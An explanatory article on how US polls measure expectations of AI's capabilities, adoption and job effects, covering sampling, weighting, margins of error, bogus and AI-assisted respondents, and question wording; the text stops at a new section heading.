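# What Americans expect of AI: surveys on its capabilities, its adoption, job loss and changing occupations

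## How surveys of Americans about AI are made

Since 2018, pollsters have asked Americans what they expect of artificial intelligence (AI), including its abilities, its adoption and its effects on work. They have run many more of these surveys since 2023, after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late November 2022. The sponsors include polling institutes, universities, a central bank and companies that sell AI. Their figures often look contradictory, with the share of Americans who fear for jobs ranging from under a quarter to nearly two thirds. These differences come partly from what the pollsters asked, and partly from whom they reached and how they counted the answers.

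Pollsters measure five expectations: how well AI can do a task, how much people and employers will use it, what it will do to the number of jobs in the country, whether respondents will lose their own job or hours, and whether they could find work afterwards. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the chatbot Claude, gave respondents 14 workplace tasks and asked how well an AI tool could do each of them today. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), from the nonpartisan Pew Research Center, asked adults how often they use chatbots, and asked those who don't how likely they were to start within a year. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked what AI would do to employment over ten years and how worried people were about losing their own job or some of their hours. The Federal Reserve Bank of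 New York asks workers for the chance that they would find a job within three months if they lost their current one today. Hardly any pollsters ask directly how easy it would be to change occupation.

The same person can be pessimistic about one of these points and optimistic about another. In the 2026 Annenberg surveys, 58% of adults expected AI to be bad for employment, while 29% worried about their own job or hours.

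### Worry, prediction and probability

Surveys can ask people about their worries, their predictions or their subjective probabilities, and these measure different things. People can worry about events they think are unlikely, such as a plane crash. A prediction, such as "fewer jobs", gives the outcome a respondent expects but doesn't show how sure they are. A subjective probability is the respondent's own estimate, from 0 to 100%, of the chance that something will happen.

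In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) used a probability question. They asked American workers for the chance that they would lose their job within two years to generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. The average answer was 20%, but the share of workers who expect to lose their jobs can be much lower. For example, if 90 workers put the chance at 10% and ten put it at 100%, the average is 19%, though only one in ten expects to lose their job. In the survey, workers who use generative AI on the job gave an average of 25%, but only about 10% of them put the chance above one half.

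Asking workers how likely they are to lose their jobs has an advantage over asking whether they are worried, because anyone can later compare the answers with what happened. If workers judge their risk correctly, about twenty of every hundred who answer 20% should lose their jobs. No rate of job loss could show that 64% was the right share of people to be worried.

### Recruiting the respondents

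Pollsters recruit a probability panel by picking people at random, for example from postal addresses, so they know each person's chance of selection. Members of an opt-in panel sign themselves up, usually online and for payment, so nobody knows how likely any given American was to join.

Pew recruits its American Trends Panel, a probability panel, by drawing households at random from a Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. It mails each household a letter and an incentive, and asks the adult with the next birthday to take part. For the survey that Gottfried and colleagues ran in February 2026, Pew sampled 5,854 panel members, and 5,119 (87%) answered. That response rate excludes people lost at earlier stages. About 12% of the people whom Pew first approached answered the recruitment survey, 74% of those then invited to join the panel agreed, and 40% of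 those who agreed were still active when the February survey began. The cumulative response rate was therefore 3% (0.12 × 0.74 × 0.40 × 0.87).

Even when a survey starts with a random sample, the people who stay may differ considerably from those who drop out. Verasight, a polling firm, cites an analysis by Enns and Rothschild of 355 surveys of likely voters taken shortly before the 2020 election. All 81 surveys with probability samples overestimated Joe Biden's share of the vote, and their average error of 6% exceeded that of the other surveys. Verasight competes with the organisations it criticises, but Courtney Kennedy, vice president for methods at Pew Research Center, concedes in Pew's *Q&A* on threats to polling that some recent election polls with probability samples were far off because the pollsters had weighted them badly.

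Anthropic hired YouGov for its survey, the Anthropic Public Record, which used an opt-in sample of people who had signed up for YouGov's panel. YouGov filled quotas for age, gender, education and race within each state. The quotas make the sample resemble each state's population on those traits, but it is still a sample of volunteers rather than a random one.

Hartley and colleagues describe their worker survey as a simple random sample, with a "probabilistic draw" from Dynata, a commercial supplier of survey respondents who join its panels in return for rewards. Every panel member has the same chance of being drawn, but workers who never joined can't be, so as a sample of American workers the survey is opt-in, like Anthropic's. Another survey supports its estimate of AI adoption. Hartley and colleagues put the share of workers who use generative AI at work in the mid-to-high 30s at the end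 of 2025, and Gottfried and colleagues found 38% of employed adults using chatbots for work tasks two months later. This agreement is weaker support for the job-loss probabilities, since people who take many paid surveys might resemble other workers in their use of AI but differ from them in how secure their jobs are.

### Weighting and the margin of error

After collecting answers, pollsters weight them, counting some more than others so that the sample matches the population. Suppose college graduates make up 50% of a sample but 35% of adults. Each graduate's answer then counts 0.7 times (35/50) and everyone else's counts 1.3 times (65/50). If 60% of the graduates and 40% of the others are worried about AI, the overall share who are worried is 50% before weighting and 47% after.

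Weighting corrects only for the traits the pollster uses. Anthropic weighted on state, age, gender, education and race or ethnicity. Hartley and colleagues used age, education, sex and race, taking the proportions from the government's monthly household survey. Pew adds religion, party, the 2024 vote and how often people use the internet. Its benchmark for internet use must include people who are rarely or never online, so it comes from a yearly survey of randomly chosen addresses, which people can answer on paper, online or by phone, according to SSRS's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey* (2026). Anthropic's weights would not correct an opt-in sample that had too many technology enthusiasts at every age and education level. The polling firm Langer Research (2026) cites eight studies for the conclusion that adjusting opt-in samples does not reliably make them more accurate.

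The margin of error is the range around a percentage that allows for chance in who entered the sample, usually at 95% confidence. For a simple random sample of n people and a share p, it is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

which is widest when p is one half. There it reduces to 0.98/√n.

Anthropic's survey has 51,993 respondents. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of ±0.43 percentage points (0.98 divided by the square root of 51,993), but Anthropic reports ±0.6 because of the design effect, the factor by which weighting and sample design raise an estimate's variance above that of a simple random sample of the same size. Since the margin grows with the square root of the variance, the design effect is (0.6/0.43)², or roughly 2. Because ±0.6 is rounded, the true value could be anywhere between about 1.6 and 2.3. The survey therefore has about as much chance error as a simple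 random sample of 27,000 people.

Anthropic accepted this loss of precision so that it could compare states. It aimed for about 1,000 people in most states, regardless of population, though Alaska yielded 232 and New York 1,902. To produce a national figure, each Californian in YouGov's sample has to count for far more than each Vermonter, and unequal weights reduce precision. A standard approximation of the loss is the average of the squared weights divided by the square of the average weight. In the example of the college graduates, where half the sample counts 0.7 and half 1.3, the result is 1.09, which is a small loss. The weights would have to be much more unequal for the result to reach 2.

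Annenberg published both the design effect (1.67) and the margin of error (±3.48 points) for its survey of June and July 2026, so the method can be checked. The simple formula gives ±2.70 points for 1,320 respondents, and multiplying that by the square root of the design effect gives ±3.49. For Pew's 5,119 respondents, the simple formula gives ±1.37 points and Pew reported ±1.6, which implies a design effect of about 1.4.

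Margins of error widen quickly for subgroups. Pew surveyed 723 adults under 30, and the margin for that group is ±4.3 points. Annenberg surveyed 213, and the same calculation gives a margin of nearly ±9 points if the design effect is no worse than for the full sample. A ten-point gap between age groups can therefore be reliable in Pew's survey but hard to distinguish from sampling error in Annenberg's.

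Pollsters can measure change over time more precisely by interviewing the same people twice. Annenberg reinterviewed 1,241 of its 1,330 spring respondents in the summer. A comparison of the two full samples showed that opposition to new local data centers rose by 11.8 points (95% interval 6.9 to 16.6). Among the people interviewed twice, it rose by 12.5 points (9.0 to 16.1). The repeat interviews also showed that individuals hold these views loosely. The correlation between respondents' first and second answers on AI's overall impact on the country, given about four months apart, was 0.64, although the national totals barely moved.

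A margin of error means less for an opt-in sample than it appears to. The formula assumes random selection, but people choose to join an opt-in panel, and adding respondents doesn't reduce the error this causes. Anthropic's ±0.6 margin describes how much the result would vary if YouGov drew again from the same sort of volunteers, but not how much those volunteers differ from the public.

### The main surveys

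The New York Fed's *Survey of Consumer Expectations*, begun in 2013, is the main American source on how likely people think they are to lose or find a job. About 1,300 household heads answer it online each month (1,200 according to the bank's FAQ page), and each stays for up to twelve months, with new members replacing those who leave. The bank first drew its sample from a household survey by the Conference Board, a business research group. About 60% of those invited took part and about 75% answered again in later months, the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics, reported at the time. According to a 2014 New York Fed speech, the bank chose the internet partly because it makes probability questions easier to ask. Gallup, a polling and consulting company, has its own probability panel and has asked about AI in surveys of all adults and of workers.

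| Survey | Sponsor | Recruitment | Population | Size | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Trends Panel, used by Gottfried and colleagues | Pew Research Center | Probability: random postal addresses | Adults, including some reached by phone | 5,119 in February 2026 | About yearly on AI |
| Gallup Panel | Gallup, alone or with partners | Probability: random addresses and phone numbers | Adults, or workers only | Varies | Several surveys a year |
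| Survey of Consumer Expectations | New York Fed | From a Conference Board household survey, at launch | Household heads | About 1,300 | Monthly, rotating |
| Annenberg national survey | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Probability: online panel | Adults | 1,330, then 1,320 | Twice in 2026 |
| Anthropic Public Record | Anthropic | Opt-in: YouGov, with quotas | Internet users aged 16 and over | 51,993 | First wave November to December 2025; more planned |
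| Worker survey by Hartley and colleagues | Emergent Ventures and the Archbridge Institute | Opt-in: random draw from Dynata | Workers aged 18 and over | 25,146 over six waves | Quarterly, December 2024 to March 2026 |

### Who is in the sample and who is missing

Differences in the population column explain some of the disagreement between polls. Annenberg found that 29% of all adults were worried about their own job or hours, but 30% of the adults surveyed said they were not working. Excluding them from the same answers raises the worried share to about 41%.

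In waves two to five of the worker survey, Hartley and colleagues put the job-loss question only to people who used generative AI at work. In March 2026 they began asking all workers. Answers averaged 25% among users and 20% among all workers. A trend line across the waves could therefore show fear of job loss falling by about five points entirely because of the change in who answered.

Household heads are the people who own or rent the home, so a 24-year-old who works full time and lives with her parents is excluded from the New York Fed's sample. This exclusion matters particularly for questions about AI, because several economists have looked for AI's first effects on employment among young people.

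Online surveys miss people who are offline. Pew interviewed 189 of its 5,119 respondents by phone to include such people. Anthropic defines its population as the internet population aged 16 and over, but weights the results to all residents of that age and reports them as the views of Americans. Leaving out people without internet access raises estimates of AI use, since they can hardly be regular chatbot users.

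Online panels may also contain a larger share of AI users than the online population does, because paid online surveys appeal to people who are comfortable with screens. The best hint of this comes from Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for researchers. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, surveyed 2,500 Prolific participants in July 2026, and about 63% said they used ChatGPT at least weekly. Five months earlier, Gottfried and colleagues had found that 44% of American adults used ChatGPT at all. The comparison is rough, since seven in ten of the Prolific participants lived in Britain, and none of the surveys in the table uses Prolific. But five months of growth is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

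### How large the opt-in error is

Pew Research Center (2023) ran the most useful general test of probability panels against opt-in samples. In June and July 2021, it gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 adults from three probability panels, including its own, and three opt-in suppliers, with a target of 5,000 people from each. It compared the weighted results with high-quality government data on 28 variables, such as voting, health and work, split into 77 categories. On average, the opt-in samples had errors about twice as large as those of the probability panels. Pew owns one of the probability panels, so it has a stake in the result, though the benchmarks came from outside Pew.

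Much of the trouble with online opt-in polls comes from respondents who make no attempt to answer truthfully. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026), by a methodologist at Pew, reports a test on 11,114 opt-in respondents from November 2024. He included four questions to which the honest answer is practically always no, such as whether they used a social network that does not exist or had visited the International Space Station. One in ten claimed to have been to the space station, and 18% said yes to at least one of these questions. A commercial screening system flagged nearly half the sample, mostly for poor written answers or for agreeing with everything, though some of those people were surely genuine.

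These respondents skew results toward "yes" and toward answers near the top of the list. Before screening, 7% of Mercer's sample answered yes to at least ten of 15 yes-or-no questions. Removing those who fell for the traps cut that to 1%. Across 13 questions with shuffled answers, putting an option first raised its share by an average of 7 points before screening and 3 points after. Matching respondents to voter records, as some campaign pollsters do, made the problem worse because many honest people refused to give their names and addresses.

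This distorts some results more than others. Kennedy, of Pew Research Center, accepts that opt-in and probability polls can agree on what all adults think about a broad topic, but opt-in polls go wrong on young adults and rare behaviour. By that standard, Anthropic's main result, that 64% of Americans worry about AI and jobs, is more reliable than its description of the 6% who use AI every day both at work and at home. If 3% of respondents ticked the highest frequency for everything, they would make up half of that group but barely change the 64%. Nobody has published a test for such respondents in the Anthropic data, and YouGov's panel may well have fewer of them than the marketplace that supplied Mercer's sample. Age comparisons also need caution, because bogus respondents disproportionately claim to be under 30.

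### Answers written by AI

Chatbots have raised a newer concern that AI is answering the surveys. A program may complete a whole survey without a person, or a person may ask a chatbot for help with some of the answers.

Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) made the broadest measurement of AI agents in online surveys, in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. They recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms and ran an automated check for AI agents. The check flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an old marketplace for small online tasks. On every other platform it flagged 1% or fewer, and the flagged answers looked more like those of old-fashioned scripts than of modern chatbots. Prolific paid for the study and built the detector, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Sean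 Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth who had shown that AI can pass for human respondents, objected that outsiders cannot examine the detector. In Prolific's own trial, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by chatbots and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people.

Sehgal and colleagues measured more directly than anyone before them how much help people get from chatbots on studies. They first surveyed 2,500 Prolific participants about whether they had ever used AI on a study. Among those asked directly, 11% said yes. Others reported only how many statements on a list were true of them, so that nobody had to admit to a particular one, and this method gave an estimate of 14%. The researchers then matched the donated chat histories of 408 weekly ChatGPT users to the times of 712,930 study submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. Over two thirds of these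 people had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but it had contributed to only 1.00% of the submissions (95% interval 0.72% to 1.32%), with no detectable rise over the three years. Twenty-one people accounted for 64% of the cases.

The figure could be too low, because the donors also used other chatbots that the researchers did not see, or too high, because all of the donors were regular ChatGPT users. Of the assisted submissions, 55% included chatbot material for a subjective answer, such as an attitude or a preference, which is a concern for opinion polls. Even so, if a chatbot supplied 1% of the answers in a poll and gave the same reply every time, it could change a national percentage by at most one point.

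Some estimates of AI use are higher. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, tested 250 American participants in mid-2025 and suspected AI use among fewer than 10% on Prolific and more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm their suspicions, and they counted a participant if a single written answer seemed to have had AI help, whereas Sehgal and colleagues counted submissions over several years. Mercer's estimate was low, with about 1% of the written answers in his sample probably written by AI, although he could catch only the obvious ones. By comparison, 18% of his respondents fell for his trap questions, so careless humans look like the larger problem for now, as Gordon and colleagues also concluded.

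Probability panels are less vulnerable to either problem. Kennedy calculates that five automated accounts, each completing 200 opt-in surveys a day at a dollar per survey, would earn $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's probability panel gets fewer than two surveys a month, is paid an average of $11 for each, and cannot open a second account.

### Sponsors and their interests

Anthropic sells the technology that its survey is about. It ends its announcement of the results by recommending its own policy proposals, including safety tests for advanced models and measures to prepare for job losses. Gallup sells advice and courses to employers, and companies that offer AI training publish polls on how unprepared workers feel. Pew, a nonprofit, takes no policy positions, and the New York Fed collects its data to inform monetary policy. The worker survey received money from Emergent Ventures, a grant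 programme at George Mason University, and from the Archbridge Institute, a think tank.

A company with a commercial interest in a survey's results may still publish unfavorable ones. Anthropic reported that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about the technology, the lowest figure for any institution it asked about. Anthropic hired YouGov to choose the respondents and collect the answers, which guards against the crudest kinds of interference. But the sponsor still decides which harms to list, how many levels of worry people can choose from, how many of those levels count as "worried", and which result leads the announcement. Readers can judge these decisions when the pollster publishes every question with the full breakdown of answers, as Pew and Annenberg do.

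## How the wording of a question changes the answer

In five polls taken between August 2025 and June 2026, pollsters asked Americans different questions about AI and jobs, and the share who worried ranged from 23% to 71%. Verasight's *About one in four Americans worry AI could take their job* (2026) reports the lowest figure. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025), on a poll for the news agency Reuters, reports the highest. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports 41%, Ipsos (2026) found 53% in a later poll for Reuters, and Anthropic found 64%. A shift in opinion can't explain the range, because the highest figure came first and Verasight began its survey only eleven days after Anthropic finished.

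| Poll | Worried | Wording | Base | Period | Answers offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, December 2025 to January 2026 | 23% | "concerned about AI taking your job in 2026" | All adults, including 28% who do not work | 2026 | Very, somewhat, not at all, I do not work |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February to March 2026 | 41% | "could lose your job or see your hours reduced" because of AI | Employed adults | No limit | Very, somewhat, not too, not at all, not working |
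| Ipsos for Reuters, June 2026 | 53% | "will put me or someone in my household out of work" | All adults | No limit | Very, somewhat, not very, not at all, not sure |
| Anthropic, November to December 2025 | 64% | Job loss, one of 20 possible harms | Residents aged 16 and over | No limit | Flag the harm, then rate worry from 1 to 5 |
| Ipsos for Reuters, August 2025 | 71% | "putting too many people out of work permanently" | All adults | No limit | Reported as concerned or not concerned |

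### Whose job

People worry more about other people's jobs than about their own. The June Ipsos poll gives the clearest evidence, because the same 4,531 adults answered questions about both on the same scale. While 53% were concerned that AI would put them or someone in their household out of work, 75% were concerned that it would eliminate jobs "in some professions". People can share the second concern without feeling threatened themselves. The August 2025 question was also easy to agree with, since few people would be happy to see "too many" others out of work.

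Asking about the household also raises the figure. If a third of workers were worried about their own jobs, and partners' worries were independent, 56% of two-earner couples would include at least one worried worker (1 − (2/3)²). The wording also lets retired people answer for a spouse or a grown child.

The figure can fall much further when workers have to predict what will happen to their own job. In the same month, Ipsos asked 1,309 employed people from the same panel to choose one of five statements about AI and their job. Only 6% chose "AI will replace my job", according to Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026), which the progressive advocacy group of that name commissioned. Another 34% thought AI was unlikely to replace their job but would help with some tasks, and 34% expected no effect. A further 12% said AI would make their work harder, and 12% said it would make their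 work less satisfying. A worker who saw a 30% chance of losing her job to AI might well say she was "somewhat concerned" in the Reuters poll, but she could not honestly choose "AI will replace my job".

In the Groundwork poll, 67% also expected AI to make the experience of American workers worse "by eliminating jobs and putting greater pressure on workers". This statement combines two claims, so people who expected only greater pressure may have chosen it. But the gap of about 60 points between expectations for the country and for the respondent's own job is far too large for this wording alone to explain.

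When a question does not specify whose interests are at stake, respondents decide for themselves. For *What Do People Really Think About AI*, Second Raven asked 500 American adults in October 2025 whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been thinking about. Among those who had considered only effects on individuals, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who had considered effects on society, most often job displacement, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. Respondents chose which effects to consider, so the two groups may already have differed in their opinions of AI. The result is a reason to specify whose job a question is about, but it does not measure how much that would change the answers.

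### How far ahead

Verasight asked about a single year. The other pollsters in the table set no time limit, so a 30-year-old could answer with the next 35 years in mind. This difference can change a person's answer even if their view of AI stays the same. A worker with a 5% chance of losing her job to AI each year has about a 40% chance of losing it within ten years (1 − 0.95¹⁰), so she could reasonably be concerned about her career without being concerned about 2026.

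The verb in the question also matters. Annenberg asked about jobs that people "could" lose, and included reduced hours, which are milder and more common than dismissal. Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026) reports a poll by the firm HarrisX and the training nonprofit Merit America, in which 49% of workers earning under $50,000 thought they could lose their jobs to AI. A worker who thinks this is unlikely can still agree that it could happen.

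### Who counts in the percentage

Annenberg's 41% leaves out people without jobs, but Verasight's 23% is a share of all respondents, including the 28.1% who do not work. Among workers alone, the share who are concerned is

23.1 / (100 − 28.1) = 32%.

The figure comparable to Annenberg's 41% is therefore 32%, and the difference in base accounts for half of the 18-point gap between the published results. The time limit and the mention of reduced hours probably explain much of the other half.

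The base can also distort comparisons between groups. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 44% of adults aged 30 to 49 were worried about their job or hours, against 8% of those aged 65 and over, but 73% of the older group were not working. Among people with jobs, the shares were about 48% and 30%, which cuts the gap from 36 points to about 18. The 30% figure is based on fewer than a hundred workers and could easily be off by ten points or more.

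### Where worry begins

Pollsters usually offer several levels of worry and then add some of them together. In the June Ipsos poll, 27% were "very concerned" about their household and another 25% were "somewhat concerned". Ipsos reported the total as 53% (the unrounded figures add up to slightly more than 52%). A headline saying that about a quarter of Americans were very concerned would have been calmer and just as accurate.

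Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* reports another poll, in which 25% of Americans were very worried about job loss, 26% somewhat worried, 25% slightly worried and 24% not worried at all. The share counted as worried is 25%, 51% or 76%, depending on whether it includes only the first group, the first two or the first three.

Anthropic asked respondents to rate their worry on a five-point scale and counted everyone above the lowest point as worried. It labels the second-lowest point "somewhat worried", whereas "somewhat concerned" is the second-highest of four levels on the Ipsos scale. "Somewhat" therefore indicates milder worry in Anthropic's survey than in Ipsos's, and the 64% whom Anthropic counted as worried includes people whom Ipsos might have recorded as "not very concerned".

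The number of answer options changes the results even if the pollster draws the line in the same place. Verasight offered nothing between "somewhat concerned" and "not concerned at all", and 68% of the workers it surveyed chose "not concerned at all". Annenberg also offered "not too worried", which 30% of the workers it surveyed chose, and only 27% were "not at all worried". The 41-point gap between the shares of completely untroubled workers is mostly because Verasight had no option for people who were slightly worried.

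### Lists and undecided respondents

Anthropic's respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms, flagged the ones that concerned them personally, and then rated how worried they were. People going through a long list often pass over items they would have endorsed if asked about each one directly, so the flagging step probably lowered the figure for job loss, while the generous cut-off raised it. Flagging also lets readers compare job loss with other harms. More people worried about job loss than about any of the other 19, and that finding depends less on the cut-off than the 64% does.

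Anthropic let respondents choose only three hopes from a list of 17 but did not limit how many fears they could report. Curing diseases was the most common hope, at 48%. Because of this difference, the survey does not show that more Americans fear for jobs than hope for cures, and Anthropic warns against the comparison.

Polls also differ in whether they offer a "not sure" option. In June 2026, 7% of the Ipsos sample chose "not sure" when asked about jobs in some professions, and 17% were not concerned. HCAMag's *AI sparks job loss concerns in US, poll shows* reports that 28% were not concerned in the August 2025 poll. Since 71% were concerned, only 1% remain, which suggests that Ipsos did not offer "not sure" that time and that some of the 28% may have had no opinion.

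### Middle options

The effect of offering a middle answer is clearest in questions about AI in general. Roser (2026) compared five surveys with probability samples in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, an article published by Our World in Data, the research site he founded. In June 2026, Pew asked whether the growing use of AI made people more concerned or more excited, and 52% said more concerned, 9% more excited, and 37% both equally. In March, Quinnipiac University asked by phone whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55% said more harm, 34% said more good, and the remaining 11% took neither side.

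The negative share is almost the same in both surveys, but the positive share is nearly four times as large in Quinnipiac's, possibly because many people who feel both ways lean positive when they have to choose. The surveys differ in other ways, though. Annenberg also offered a middle answer when it asked about AI's impact on the country over ten years. On that question, 39% answered negatively, 18% positively and 35% chose the middle, so some people with negative views seem to have chosen the middle answer too.

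In all five surveys, more people were negative than positive. But the ratio of negative to positive answers varied widely. It was almost six to one in Pew's survey, about two to one in Annenberg's and 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's. A journalist can safely report that Americans lean against AI, but Pew's ratio reflects how it asked the question as much as what the public thinks.

Pew also changed the wording within its own trend. Roser points out that in 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave a short definition, with recognizing speech or pictures as examples. People who were more concerned then outnumbered those who were more excited by about two to one. Dropping these harmless examples could explain part of the increase in that ratio since 2021, though a lot has also happened in AI over that time.

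Researchers disagree about whether to offer a middle answer. *Can Humans Detect AI* (2026) omits it from a question about remote work, citing 2002 research by Krosnick and colleagues that found some respondents choose the middle to avoid thinking. But many people expect AI to bring both benefits and harms, and removing the middle answer makes them report a preference they may not have.

Two polls about jobs that offered a middle answer got similar results. Verasight's *68% of Americans expect AI to cause widespread job losses* (2026) found that 68% agreed this would happen within ten years, 21% were neutral and 11% disagreed. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in June and July how AI would affect employment over ten years, 58% expected a negative impact, 23% an equally positive and negative one, and 12% a positive one, while 7% were not sure. The pessimistic answers differ by 10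 points, and Annenberg's unsure respondents could account for most of that gap. Both pollsters asked about the whole country over ten years, and their results are far closer together than those in the table.

### Experiments on wording and information

Polls that word a question differently usually differ in other ways too, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a single phrase. Researchers can measure that effect by randomly assigning people to different versions of the same question.

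An early test found that wording had almost no effect. *General attitudes toward AI*, part of a 2018 survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how 2,000 Americans rated the statement that a technology requires careful management. Some read about AI, some about robots and some about both. According to *Appendix C* of the same survey, the average agreement score was 1.49 for AI. It was 0.03 lower for AI and robots together (standard error 0.04) and 0.09 lower for robots (standard error 0.05). Both differences could be due to chance. However, more than eight in ten people agreed overall, which left little room for the wording to matter, and a more divisive statement might have given a different result.

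People may picture different things even when surveys use the same word. In another part of the 2018 survey, most respondents thought that virtual assistants and driverless cars used AI, but most assumed that Google Search and Google Translate did not. After several years of chatbots, many people probably picture something else, so long-term changes in their answers about "AI" may partly reflect a change in what the word means to them.

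*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing AI as if it were human makes people expect more of it. Critics have argued that such language exaggerates what AI can do and feeds fears about jobs. The researchers recruited Americans through Prolific and analyzed the answers of 815 who passed a reading test. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Some read about language models, in articles that described either how the models "think and make the decisions they do" or "the mechanisms behind them". Others read about recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films, in articles that also came in two versions.

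Six of the questions were about AI replacing people: whether AI would match or surpass human doctors and teachers in 10 to 20 years, whether participants would prefer it in those roles, and whether it would replace human experts and human interaction more generally. Human-like language made no detectable difference to the combined answers. Across the whole study, the evidence favored no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other, the ability of AI teachers. Among participants who read about language models, there was weak evidence that the wording affected views of AI teachers, but with 13 measures, one weak result could easily be chance.

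A further 97 of the 815 participants read articles warning of catastrophic dangers from AI. Their view of AI's effect on society became much more negative, but their expectations about human workers hardly changed. For the combined questions on replacement, Hou and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 7 in favor of no change, meaning that the answers were about seven times as probable if the articles had no effect as if they had one. Participants answered the same questions twice within an hour, so a wish to be consistent may have hidden some real changes. That can't be the whole explanation, because their views on society changed a great deal in the same session.

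Arntz and co-authors told randomly chosen people that, according to research, automation has had no net effect on employment. This reduced their concern on average, but the effects on their behavior and on the policies they supported depended on their prior beliefs, and sometimes ran in opposite directions. A pollster who introduces a question with a reassuring statistic should therefore expect less worry, but can't predict what people will want the government to do.

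Forecasts of when AI will arrive have a less obvious effect. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment in which the researchers Menon and Zhang showed American adults a forecast that human-level AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or showed them no forecast. ScienceBlog reports that people shown the 2060 forecast worried more about losing jobs within the next decade than people shown the 2026 forecast, and that support for policies such as retraining barely changed. Menon and Zhang suspect that many people didn't believe human-level AI was two years away. This is plausible, but they did not test how credible people found the forecasts.

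Support for AI seems to depend more on broad framing than on small choices of vocabulary. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues found that people who had read about AI as "social progress" supported it more than those who had read about it as a "Pandora's box". Pictures, including menacing robots from films, made no difference on their own. Hou and colleagues likewise conclude that the substance of a text probably matters more than its style.

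The order of questions can have the same effect, because earlier questions put ideas in people's minds. In the published questionnaire for the June poll by Ipsos, the questions about AI and unemployment follow several about the construction of data centers, an unpopular subject. This may have raised concern, but a pollster would have to ask the questions in a different order as well to measure by how much. None of the experiments described here varied the features that differ most in the table, such as whose job is at risk and by when. A pollster could test the first of these cheaply by asking half of a sample about "your job" and the other half about "your household".

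### Answers given as probabilities

Asking for a probability avoids vague words such as "somewhat", but people are not used to giving one. Many choose round numbers, and some answer 50% because they have no idea. Suppose three quarters of workers put their chance of losing their job at 10%, and the rest answer 50% to mean "I don't know". The average is 20% (0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 50), twice what everyone with an opinion answered. The median, or middle answer, is 10%. Pollsters can partly solve this by asking people who answer 50% whether they mean an even chance or are unsure.

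Careless answers also push the average up when the true risk is low. Someone with a 2% risk who answers 30% overestimates it by 28 points, but nobody with that risk can underestimate it by more than 2, so the errors don't cancel out. Publishing the median and the full range of answers along with the average would let readers see when this has happened.

People also tend to give a high probability to a cause that the question names. A worker who thinks about losing her job in general may not think of AI, but a question about AI brings it to mind. If pollsters asked separately about losing a job to AI, a recession, a merger and a move abroad, her four answers could easily add up to more than the chance she would give of losing it for any reason. The 20% average that Hartley and colleagues found for losing a job to generative AI within two years may be too high for this reason. Pollsters could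 check by also asking about the chance of losing the job for any reason over the same period, which can't be lower than the chance of losing it to AI.

The 2018 survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI asked respondents how likely each of 15 global disasters was within ten years, with each disaster serious enough to harm at least a tenth of the world's population. Their average answers imply that about eight of the 15 would happen. Many people may have answered near the center of the scale, since the middle choice was 40% to 60% and eight out of 15 is 53%. Respondents may also have been too gloomy about the world, or taken "harm" to mean something mild.

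Respondents ranked these disasters more sensibly than they estimated the probability of each. The public and nearly 1,000 experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum both named extreme weather, natural disasters and cyberattacks as the three most likely. Average probabilities of job loss may likewise be more useful for comparing occupations, or the same workers over time, than for estimating how many people will lose their jobs.

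## What Americans think AI can do now and will be able to do

Many Americans think AI already does office work at least as well as people do. In Anthropic's Public Record survey of late 2025, 75% said AI was as good as humans or better at research, the highest share for any of the 14 workplace tasks in the survey. The lowest was 44%, for service and support.

These shares are high partly because of how Anthropic counted. Respondents used a five-point scale, and "as good or better" covers the top three points. Someone answering at random would choose one of those three 60% of the time, so 75% is less one-sided than it looks. The combined figure also doesn't separate people who thought AI was better than humans from those who thought it was only as good.

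The figures were much lower when Pew asked adults a stricter question in August 2024, whether AI today would do various tasks better than the people whose job it is. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* reports that the share who thought it would ranged from 10% for parole decisions to 26% for medical diagnoses. These figures exclude people who answered that AI would do about the same. Because the two surveys differ in this way and asked about different tasks, they can't show whether Americans' confidence in AI grew between 2024 and 2025.

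Pew asked the same question of AI experts, whom it found among authors and speakers at AI conferences. They rated AI higher than the public did on many of the tasks. For example, 51% of experts thought AI would do better than professional drivers, compared with 19% of the public. But the two groups nearly agreed about songwriting, with 16% of experts and 14% of the public favoring AI. The public was also less sure of its answers. On customer service, 16% of adults and 4% of experts did not know who would do better.

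### AI in respondents' own work

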